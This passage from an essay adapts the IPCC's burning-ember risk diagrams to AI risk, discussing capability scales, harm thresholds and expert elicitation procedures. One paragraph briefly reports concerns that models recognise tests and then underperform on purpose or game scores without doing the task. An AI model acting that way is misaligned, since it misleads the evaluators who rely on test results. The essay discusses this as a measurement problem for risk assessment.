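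Speed matters at least as much for AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that by October 2026 capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, a hospital has six months to prepare for a step in capability that used to take a year, but the ember would show the same colour in both cases.

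### A single test or the hardest task

The simplest scale is the score on one relevant benchmark, such as a hacking benchmark when essential services are at risk. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement at their workshop that benchmarks for risk modelling should fit specific scenarios. Existing models of cyberattack risk use two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts can look at the tasks and consider what a criminal would do with the same skill.

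Test scores saturate. A percentage can't go above 100, so a test can't distinguish between models that get nearly everything right. Nor can it distinguish between models that get nearly everything wrong. Because models improve quickly, each test is informative for only a short time. If an ember used a test score as its scale, new models would soon all be near the top, whether or not the danger was still growing.

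Ranking models by the hardest task they can complete delays that problem, since testers can add harder tasks. It also gives experts something concrete, such as "can break into a simulated company network without help". But the steps are few and uneven. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors broke through in every completed run, so the test shows two points on the scale with nothing between them. The scale also stops at the hardest task anyone has built so far. This kind of ranking puts models in order without showing how far apart they are, so a transition "somewhere between the fourth and fifth task" may cover a small or a very large change in danger.

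### METR's time horizon

METR turns the difficulty of tasks into a continuous scale by counting the human working time they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written like this:

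P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the AI takes, because the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success, its horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The curve through those two points gives about a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours. For 95% success, the task would have to take a person under four minutes, although METR warns that it would need many more tasks to measure such high reliability properly.

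Horizons have grown a great deal since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

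At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Over three years, about the time it takes to write an IPCC report, it would grow a thousandfold, so a one-week horizon would become about twenty years of work. METR cannot pay people to spend twenty years on a test task, so long before the horizon reached that length, "human working time" would have to be estimated for tasks nobody had tried.

The scale has already nearly reached its upper limit once. METR (2026) reported in February that its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from that period, was 5 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with measurements at the top of the scale.

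Changes in method have also shifted the results. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

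So the time horizon is better for tracking the pace of progress than for setting a transition at, say, 20 hours. An error of a factor of 2.3 is large in hours, but at the current pace it amounts to only about four months of progress.

Equal distances on the scale may also not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If an ember spaced multiples of time evenly, risk would seem to rise slowly in one stretch and suddenly in another, partly because of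 how METR marks the scale.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Few models take all the same tests, but if one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, test B allows a comparison between them. Ho and colleagues built the method on around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They assume that each model has a single capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, which describes how quickly scores rise. Leaving aside points from guessing:

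score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known scores at once. On an invented easy test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, models with capabilities of 150, 160 and 170 would score 88%, 98% and 99.8%, which barely separates the last two. On a harder test with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, they would score 5%, 27% and 73%. The scale can continue upwards as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests.

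The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, rather as Celsius set two fixed points with freezing and boiling water. Epoch AI gives these values, using data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
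| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 143.6 | 141.6–146.2 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest value in that data. If the trend has continued, a model that sets a new record in early December 2026 should score about 169, with a range of 165 to 175. The intervals of the top models overlap, so the index can't be used to tell which is best, and the interval for Claude Fable 5 is as wide as five or six months of progress.

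A more basic weakness of the index for judging risk is the assumption behind it that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues call over-simplified. Two models that score 160 could differ greatly in how much they know about viruses. The number also has no everyday meaning. An expert on hospital security can picture a system that does a week of skilled work unaided, but would have to ask someone else what a score of 160 means. And the index has the same faults as its benchmarks, which developers can train for and which seldom resemble messy real work.

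### The same score in different hands

Neither the time horizon nor the index measures how dependable a model is. A horizon at 50% success is the length of task that a model completes about half the time. That may be the right figure for assessing attacks, since a criminal can try again, but not for a hospital that relies on the model to read scans.

Even for attacks, retrying can help less than the success rate suggests. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would therefore get an attacker through at most about two thirds of such tasks, whereas five independent attempts at 50% would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Whoever draws the ember needs to state both the success rate and the number of attempts.

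Unlike a temperature reading, a test score can also be distorted by the model's response to being tested. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were concerned that models may recognise a test and might then behave differently from how they behave in use. A model that held back would get too low a score. Gaming makes the score too high, because the model finds a trick that earns points without doing the task. METR has people check suspicious runs for such tricks. The two errors need not cancel out, and a correction for one model may be wrong for the next.

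The cost of using a capability affects the risk but not the test score. The same capability poses a different danger to household savings when only a wealthy state can afford it than when an attack costs a few dollars. A diagram whose vertical axis shows only capability places both cases at the same height. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls over time, so that level tends to become more widely affordable after it first appears. A colour that was right in the first year may therefore be too pale a few years later.

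It also matters which model goes on the diagram. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Instant came out within two weeks of each other but are 18 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier. By the same measure, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the data, are about four months apart. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. A climate diagram needs only one line for present warming because there is one atmosphere, but an AI diagram would need at least three: one for the strongest known system, one for the strongest system whose weights anyone can download, and one for the system that most people use. The last two may matter most for fraud against households, while the first probably matters most for an attack by a state on a power grid.

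### Whether one scale can serve every column

A common scale makes columns easy to compare, which is the main attraction of Epoch's index. But the scale only works if the general score rises in step with the abilities that threaten each valued system, and there are signs that it doesn't. METR found similar exponential trends across different fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models that did well on checkable tasks struggled with judgement. When AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured mostly on software is reasonable evidence about attacks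 on computer networks, but much weaker evidence about influencing voters, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

It is probably better to give each column its own scale, with each step describing something a model can do. For essential services, the steps might run from finding known flaws to breaking into a defended network without human help. Researchers could list approximate scores on Epoch's index beside the steps and update them as new models arrive. If a benchmark saturated, they would replace the test and keep the description, so the experts' judgements would still apply. The drawback is that readers could no longer draw one line across all the columns and compare the colours. The IPCC accepted this drawback when it drew some embers against sea level or carbon dioxide instead of temperature.

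Each column would also need a note of the conditions it assumes, like the adaptation notes on climate embers. Without one, the results can be hard to interpret. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues kept their description of "pragmatic" precautions deliberately short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. So nobody knows exactly which policies would produce a fall from 21.5% to 12%.

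For hospital care, the note might read: "Anyone can download the model. Attackers have removed its safeguards. An attack costs about $50 in computing, and criminals can make ten attempts. Hospitals install security updates within a month and keep backups that work offline. They have had a year to prepare since models first reached this level." Experts would need to use a separate column for a model that only the company can run, with its safeguards on.

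## Defining the levels of risk

Once a column has a scale and stated conditions, the experts who colour it need to mean the same thing by "high". The IPCC revised its definition of "risk" during the Sixth Assessment cycle because its working groups had interpreted and applied the word differently (IPCC, 2021). If one expert on hospital security calls a week of cancelled operations "high" and another reserves the word for mass deaths, they will put the transition to high risk at very different levels of AI capability, even if they agree about everything the AI would do.

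### The IPCC's four levels

Marbaix and colleagues set out the scale that the IPCC has used since 2014:

| Level | Colour | Definition, in slightly plainer words |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | White | No impacts that experts can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Moderate | Yellow | Impacts that experts can detect and attribute to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| High | Red | Severe and widespread impacts that rate high on at least one of four criteria |
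| Very high | Purple | Very high risk of severe impacts, with significant irreversibility or lasting hazards, and limited ability to adapt |

The four criteria are the size of the consequences, their likelihood, their timing and persistence, and the ability to respond. Experts also consider them at the moderate level.

Scientists detect an impact by showing that something has changed, such as corals bleaching more often, and attribute it by showing that climate change contributed. A column turns yellow when they can do both, red when the harm is bad enough, and purple when people can neither undo the harm nor adapt to it. Better research can therefore turn a column yellow at a lower temperature even if the damage is the same.

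Even these definitions leave room for interpretation. Zommers and colleagues describe the 2014 purple level more strictly, as one at which all the criteria were very high. In the 2022 report, authors who listed the most important individual risks used numerical thresholds for "severe" where they could, while those who updated the five reasons for concern used the verbal definitions. The IPCC warns that "severe" in the list of individual risks does not exactly match either "high" or "very high".

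The limits to adaptation are especially open to dispute, because some are physical and others depend on money and politics. The 2022 report gives coral reefs as an example of a hard limit, since restoring and managing them stops working above 2 °C of warming. Farmers face a soft limit when social, economic or political obstacles keep them from planting climate-resilient crops that already exist. Similarly, a hospital faces a soft limit when it cannot afford to replace scanners that run outdated software. It faces a hard limit if attackers publish its patients' psychiatric records, because no amount of money will make the records private again.

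It helps to settle such questions early. Zommers and colleagues report that the experts for the 2019 land report narrowed their range for the transition to very high risk once they agreed on what counted as adaptation and as a limit to it. Part of the apparent uncertainty about the climate had come from disagreement over definitions.

### Putting numbers in the definitions

The land report also defined its levels with numbers. Its experts reviewed more than 300 journal articles and agreed on thresholds before they judged any temperatures. A risk counted as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people, or between 50 million and 300 million hectares of land. Fifty million hectares is about the area of Spain, and 300 million is somewhat less than the area of India. The IPCC normally uses "likely" to mean a probability of 66% to 100%.

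With cut-offs like these, if one expert places a transition at 1.5 °C and another at 2.5 °C, they disagree about how many people warming will harm, and they can look for evidence. But the two measures can conflict. If a drought covers 20 million hectares where 5 million people live, the number of people is above the range for "moderate" and the area of land is below it. The definition therefore needs a rule for which measure takes priority. It also needs to specify what counts as harm, because otherwise a farmer who loses a tenth of a harvest would count the same as one who starves.

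The 2019 report on oceans and ice used points instead. For places such as coastal cities and atolls, it scored nine measures of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, subtracted points for adaptation, and read the level of risk from the total. Readers can check that sum, but adding the points assumes that a given amount of sea wall offsets a given density of buildings, which is itself a judgement.

### How far fact and value can be separated

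Someone still has to choose between a cut-off of 1 million people and one of 100,000. The 2007 report tried to keep such choices separate from the science. It applied six of its seven criteria and left the other, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers. The last column of the table below shows where value judgments can enter each criterion.

| Criterion | What makes an impact more serious | A value judgement it can involve |
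|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | It affects more people or land, or does more intense damage | Whether to count deaths, money or species |
| Timing | It comes soon or suddenly | How much harm in the distant future matters |
| Persistence and reversibility | It lasts, like a near-permanent drought, or is final, like an extinction | How long counts as permanent |
| Likelihood and confidence | It is probable, and the evidence is firm | How much to fear an unlikely disaster |
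| Potential for adaptation | People have few workable defences | What people should have to pay or give up |
| Distribution | It falls unevenly by region, income, sex or age | What is fair |
| Importance of the system | Unique species or many livelihoods depend on it | What matters, and to whom |

Separating the six criteria from the seventh does not separate facts from values. The IPCC (2007) classed scale, timing and persistence as largely factual, but it found value judgements in fairness, aversion to risk and assumptions about adaptation, which all bear on criteria that the authors applied. It added that even choosing among the factual criteria "has a normative component".

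Suppose one cyberattack closes a regional hospital for three days and four patients die, while another locks ten million people out of their bank accounts for the same three days. The bank attack is far larger measured by people affected, but smaller measured by deaths. An expert has to choose a measure before calling either one "high", and no evidence about AI will settle that choice. The IPCC is more open about this in its 2022 report than in its 2007 one, calling severity "a context-specific judgement" and saying that values determine how important a risk is.

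Setting the cut-offs first would separate the value judgement more cleanly from the factual estimate. Governments, or a panel of the people who would bear the harm, could fix the cut-offs in writing, and the experts would then estimate the capability at which AI crosses them. Whether 1,000 deaths a year is "high" is for the public to decide, while the experts would estimate the capability at which AI would cause that many, which is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer. If the experts gave estimates for several cut-offs, a reader who disagreed with the official one could redraw the colours without asking them again.

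### The harm scales already in use for AI

Lawmakers and researchers have already set cut-offs for AI risk, but these cut-offs differ widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety precautions, sets a single cut-off. It treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both call for assessments of large-scale risk but largely don't specify how to do them.

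*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) grades harm in six bands, which begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The table compares both with the five levels in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, treating each event as a single incident that meets the law's other conditions.

| Event | SB 53 | Saeri and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues |
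|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths | Catastrophic | Substantial | Tragic (second of six) |
| 5,000 deaths | Catastrophic | Severe | Severe (third) |
| 2 million deaths | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Devastating (fourth) |

Two experts on the same panel, one used to the California law and the other to the Delphi study, could use "catastrophic" for events whose death tolls differ 20,000-fold. The law's threshold is low because it marks the risks that a company has to plan for. An ember needs several thresholds, and it needs to count harm that builds up. If fraudsters use AI to take $2,000 from each of a million households, the total loss is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. An ember for household savings would therefore have to use yearly totals.

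Any definition of the form "so many deaths or so many dollars" also sets an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. SB 53 equates one person killed or seriously hurt with $20 million. Four of Wisakanto and colleagues' six bands value a death at $10 million. In the Delphi study, catastrophic harm began at a million deaths or $100 billion, which values a death at $100,000. The researchers probably didn't intend to put a price on lives, but experts who follow the definitions will rate harms as if they had. On the Delphi scale, a $200 billion loss in which nobody dies is catastrophic and 10,000 deaths are only severe, although the two are equal at SB 53's rate.

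The evidence does not determine where a band should begin. Wisakanto and colleagues set their cut-offs by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on) and rounding, so that the bands widen as harm cascades through society. The examples they attach to the bands, such as a plane crash for "tragic" and Hurricane Katrina for "severe", may do more than the cut-offs to make experts agree.

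### Tracing harm to AI

The IPCC's moderate level requires assessors to measure the harm and trace it to its cause. Tracing harm to AI is hard because incident records rarely show whether the attackers used it. A hospital may report how intruders got in and what they locked, but its investigators often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. An AI company may have a log of the attacker's requests, but not if the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer. Even proof that criminals used AI doesn't establish uplift. If they had a chatbot translate the ransom note, for example, it may have made no difference to the harm.

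Statistics help only when the numbers are large. A country might average 40 criminal attacks on hospitals a year, then have 52 in the year after a powerful new model comes out. If attacks were independent and nothing had changed, chance would produce 52 or more about one year in 25. Real attacks come in waves as gangs form and break up, so the rise is weaker evidence of a change than that figure suggests. A clear rise could still have other causes, such as higher ransom payments or better reporting. A standard question about AI on incident forms, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, would at least show how often investigators don't know whether AI was involved.

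Waiting for attribution is slow, and for rare catastrophes it also gives a false impression of safety. Suppose AI creates a 1 in 50 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people, which averages 20,000 deaths a year. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without such a pandemic. A column based on attributed harm would stay white for all of those years, and then might go straight to purple. The IPCC avoided green in 2001 because it would have given the same false impression.

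The climate panel can judge the risk of events that haven't happened yet by using early physical evidence, which AI risk assessment may lack. According to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, the latest IPCC assessment puts the transition to moderate risk for large-scale singular events between 0.7 and 1 °C, with high confidence. No ice sheet has collapsed, but ice sheets thin before they collapse, and researchers could draw on evidence from them, the Amazon and coral reefs. A pandemic virus that nobody has released yet leaves no comparable evidence.

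### Bands of likelihood

The alternative is to estimate the chance of harm that hasn't happened. Nuclear engineers do this with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break a possible accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step and combine the estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes people can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail, an assumption that suits a reactor better than a general-purpose AI system.

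Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method by asking for ranges. They argue that waiting for empirical evidence creates "a systematic blind spot", but that an exact probability for something unprecedented would be false precision. The assessor describes how an ability could lead to harm, estimates each step, writes down the assumptions, and picks a band of severity and a band of likelihood for a stated period, such as one year or five. Most likelihood bands are ten times as wide at the top as at the bottom. A grid then converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this:

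| Chance during the period | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The imagined pandemic, at 1 in 50 and a million deaths, scores 7 over one year, before anyone has died.

The grid also contains value judgements. Three of the cells above hold a 7, but the expected deaths at the bottom of their bands are 70, 400 and 3,500. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would rate the last 50 times higher than the first. It is also easy to leave gaps between bands. A probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion fits none of the likelihood bands, and the Delphi study's levels of loss have a similar gap.

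Wisakanto and colleagues concede that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart and that different assessors may not reproduce each other's results. Coarse bands limit the effect of these errors, since misjudging likelihood by one band usually moves the result by one level. Users had only begun testing the workbook for applying the method when the paper appeared, so the paper offers no evidence that separate teams would reach the same levels.

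### Evidence for and evidence against

A band still expresses uncertainty as a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that this is often the wrong tool. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse.) Probability describes randomness well, but most of the uncertainty about new AI risks comes from ignorance.

Lohn's example is a die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among six faces, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief. Only two faces rule a star out, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has a star. An expert on AI can likewise divide up a total of 1 into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*):

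Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts who both say "25%" may mean very different things:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who claims to know everything relevant | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who claims to know almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

Different probabilities can also be compatible with the same Belief. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that it is mathematically possible for both groups to have a Belief of 0.05% and differ only over the evidence against extinction and how much they don't know. However, the reasons the groups gave suggest that their Beliefs differed as well.

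Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would provide information that the IPCC's confidence levels don't, because "low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or disputed without indicating which outcome it supports.

Plausibility would make a poor cut-off by itself. It is close to 100% for any disaster that nobody has studied, so a rule that turned a column red at 50% would mark such disasters red simply because nobody had studied them. Lohn expects large Plausibility figures and thinks they may motivate stronger policy. He also admits that experts have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities, and that different ways of combining their answers can give strange and conflicting results. The extra questions are most useful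 for risks like an engineered pandemic. Lohn notes that cyberattacks are common enough for ordinary statistics to work in many cases.

### A draft for hospital care

The table below adapts the IPCC's levels to cyberattacks on hospitals in a country of about 60 million people. "Extra" deaths are those that would not have happened without AI. The figures are illustrative, and a government would have to choose its own.

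| Level | Draft definition |
|---|---|
| Undetectable | Neither condition for "moderate" holds |
| Moderate | Investigators can attribute harm to patients to AI with at least medium confidence, or the yearly chance of 1,000 or more extra deaths is at least 1 in 1,000 |
| High | At least 100 extra deaths a year are likely (66% or more), or the yearly chance of 1,000 or more is at least 1 in 50 |
| Very high | A condition for "high" holds, normal care would take over a year to return, and no defence that hospitals could install within a year would halve the harm |

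The second condition for "moderate" lets experts assign that level before a disaster has happened. They should record which condition they relied on, so that the diagram can show estimated risk differently from attributed harm, perhaps by hatching the colour. For capabilities that no AI system has reached, applying the first condition means predicting what investigators will one day be able to prove, so experts will have to rely mostly on estimated risk.

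The draft's thresholds also reflect a value judgment that one large disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years. Either a 66% chance of 100 deaths or a 1 in 50 chance of 1,000 is enough to turn the column red, though the first averages 66 deaths a year and the second only 20. A government that disagreed would raise the 1 in 50 to about 1 in 15, so that the two averages roughly matched.

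## Asking the experts

Once the levels are defined, experts have to judge how capable AI would need to be for a risk to pass from one level to the next. For years, IPCC authors made similar judgements through informal discussion, for both the 2001 embers and the melting of Antarctic ice.

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton who has worked on several IPCC reports, criticised the informal way experts reached their conclusions. In Princeton University's *New tool puts a consistent value on experts' uncertainty on climate change* (2016), he recalled that the scientists writing the 2007 report discussed ice loss largely behind closed doors. They decided that the models were too uncertain to say how much ice Antarctica would lose this century, but they had no consistent procedure that an outsider could trace. The next report gave figures because the models had improved, but a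 small number of people still arrived at them informally. Both conclusions may have been right, but nobody outside the room could check the reasoning behind them. Sander van der Linden, a behavioural researcher at Princeton, warned that the public could take the missing figure in the 2007 report to mean that the problem was unimportant.

In *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016), Oppenheimer, Christopher Little and Roger Cooke called for formal methods that other researchers could reproduce. They demonstrated one called probabilistic inversion, which adjusts a model's projections to reflect what experts believe about them. Claudia Tebaldi, a climate scientist not involved in the work, welcomed the idea but pointed out that IPCC teams would need a collaborator with the skills to carry it out.

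### What can go wrong on a panel

A procedure for asking experts has to limit several biases. Anchoring means that the first number people hear or give pulls their later answers towards it. If the chair of a hospital panel opens with "I'd say about 10%", few members will answer 60%. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside those ranges more often than the experts expect. Junior members may defer to a famous colleague. A panel of like-minded people can agree quickly because they all make the same mistake, which is hard for them to notice.

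Zommers and colleagues add that people judge by whatever comes to mind most easily, so an expert who spent last month cleaning up after a ransomware attack may overrate the chance of another. People also tend to spread their answers across the options on a form. This may have affected the Delphi study of AI risks, in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Someone who split the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%, close to the highest average in the study.

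### Four procedures

Structured expert elicitation is a written procedure for choosing experts, questioning them and combining their answers, designed to limit such biases. The best-known versions differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another.

| Procedure | How experts answer | Contact between them | How the group's answer emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Privately, in several rounds | None, but they see each other's anonymous answers | Organisers combine the final answers |
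| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | Privately, then as a group | A meeting with a trained facilitator | The group agrees on one probability distribution |
| Cooke's classical model | Privately, once | None | Organisers give more weight to experts who did well on test questions |
| IDEA | Privately, before and after a discussion | A discussion with a facilitator | Organisers combine the second set of answers |

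Delphi suits large panels whose members live far apart. Anonymity protects junior members, and nobody has to back down in public. But experts who never talk may not discover that they understood a question differently, and some may move towards the average just because it is the average.

SHELF works best for a few important quantities with complicated evidence. Six to ten experts usually take part. After training in probability, they each give their own estimates, then discuss what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing everyone. An expert can therefore accept the group's answer without giving up their own opinion. The method takes time, money and a skilled facilitator. Because everyone knows who gave which answer, a forceful member can still sway the rest.

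In Cooke's classical model, experts first answer questions from their own field whose true answers the organisers already know. For each question, they give a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about two. They would miss six or more only about one time in 90, so an expert who does is probably overconfident. Very wide ranges would avoid misses but give little information, so the scoring also favours narrow ones. Experts who do well on both counts have more influence on the combined answer.

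Of the four methods, only this one routinely checks how well the experts estimate. Its weak point for AI is the choice of test questions. A panel on hospital care could estimate how many hospitals reported ransomware attacks last year, or how long they took to recover. An expert who does well on those questions understands today's attacks, but may be no better than anyone else at predicting attacks by systems that don't exist yet.

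IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Murray, Barrett and colleagues chose it for their cyberattack models and describe it as a modified form of Delphi. Experts first look into the question and answer privately. They then see the anonymous answers, discuss why they differ, and answer privately again. The discussion can clear up misunderstandings, and the second private answer lets experts disregard a forceful colleague whose arguments were weak.

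For quantities, IDEA asks each question in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The order of the questions keeps experts from choosing a best estimate first and then adding a little on each side. Suppose an expert thinks that ransomware will close between 2 and 20 hospitals next year, with a best estimate of 6, and is 70% confident in the range. To compare this range with other experts' answers, the organisers can widen it proportionally to a 90% range, which gives about 1 to 24. This assumes that the expert's 70% ranges contain the true value 70% of the time, and IDEA does not check this unless the organisers add test questions.

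According to Zommers and colleagues, reviews of these methods have found none that is best for every purpose. They also describe the consensus development conference, an open meeting lasting several days where outsiders present their views to a panel. It seems a poor way to estimate probabilities, because panel members don't answer privately. But it might work for choosing cut-offs, such as how many deaths count as "high", since the people who would bear the harm could speak.

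### How the 2019 land report placed its colours

The IPCC's 2019 report on land combined features of Delphi and SHELF. Before the exercise began, the organisers documented the research question, the rules for recruiting experts, the reading material, and the plans for collecting and analysing the answers, so nobody could change the analysis after seeing an unwelcome result. Eight of the report's authors took part, from different chapters, regions and disciplines.

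The team began by entering the findings of more than 300 journal articles in a shared database. *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material* (Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy et al., 2019) contains the resulting tables, which have columns for the impact at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 °C and for the potential to adapt. Many cells are empty because most studies did not cover every temperature. Others were extrapolated. For example, one study found that rice yields fell by 10% for each degree of warming at night, and the table lists losses of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at 1 to 4 °C. Those figures assume that the trend is linear and that nights warm as much as the global average. Readers can see this and object, which they could not do in 2001.

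The experts then went through three rounds. In the first, each expert privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, in degrees of warming, for every transition on every ember, and explained the choice. The organisers removed the names, plotted the answers and sent them to the whole group. In the second round, the experts could revise their figures, and those who differed from the others typically went back to the literature. The third was a group discussion with a facilitator, who made sure the panel considered minority views supported by evidence. An expert presented each ember and cited the studies behind each transition, and the group discussed it until everyone agreed.

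In the second round, the experts' answers for the food supply stability ember moved closer together on the transitions from undetectable to moderate risk and from high to very high, but hardly changed on the transition from moderate to high. The narrowing could mean that the experts had learned from each other's evidence or that they didn't want to disagree with the group. It is mildly reassuring that answers on the middle transition stayed spread out, because pressure to conform would probably have narrowed all three. But this evidence comes from one ember and eight experts, who then had to agree on a single range for that transition anyway.

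In the final discussion, the panel also had to balance precision against confidence. Policymakers find a narrow transition more useful, but experts are less confident in a narrower range. The panel therefore looked for the narrowest range in which it could still have as much confidence as possible. To use invented figures, the same evidence might support a transition from 1.5 to 1.8 °C with medium confidence or one from 1.2 to 2.2 °C with high confidence. Readers of the diagram can easily miss that the width and the confidence level mean little without each other.

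Zommers and colleagues think the procedure may have reduced anchoring and deference. That is plausible, but several of them had worked on the land report, and nobody ran an informal panel on the same evidence for comparison. The researchers would still like more varied experts, clearer measures of risk and a moderator who is neither a chapter author nor a panel member.

The effort that elicitation demands can also leave a region with no embers. Marbaix and colleagues report that the team writing the 2022 chapter on Central and South America drew embers for a draft, then deleted them because they had found the elicitation too difficult.

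An AI panel could copy most of this, but rather than asking experts to name a capability level, it should probably give them each level and ask how many extra deaths a year to expect if attackers had such a system. The land experts could name any temperature because temperature is continuous. If the capability scale consists of described steps, such as "breaks into a defended network without human help", experts can only name a step, not a point between two steps. The four questions of IDEA fit the new wording, and organisers could use the answers to work out the colours for any cut-off.

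### How the 2019 ocean report scored the risk

For rising seas, the IPCC's other 2019 report used points instead of direct estimates of a transition. In *Sea Level Rise and Implications for Low Lying Islands, Coasts and Communities*, Oppenheimer, Glavovic and colleagues (2019) assessed four kinds of coast: wealthy cities, large farming deltas in the tropics, towns on atolls, and Arctic communities. They based the points on published studies and on real places, such as Rotterdam and Shanghai for the cities and Malé, the capital of the Maldives, for the atolls.

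Eight experts scored nine metrics, including coastal flooding, erosion, salt in the groundwater and the density of buildings. They scored four coasts with sea levels 43, 84 and 110 centimetres higher by 2100, each with a modest and a maximum response. The maximum response combined sea walls, restored ecosystems, measures against sinking land and the relocation of people, and assumed minimal financial and political obstacles. The scoring produced 24 totals, each on a scale from 0 to 75. The experts divided that scale into nine bands, from "undetectable" to "extremely high".

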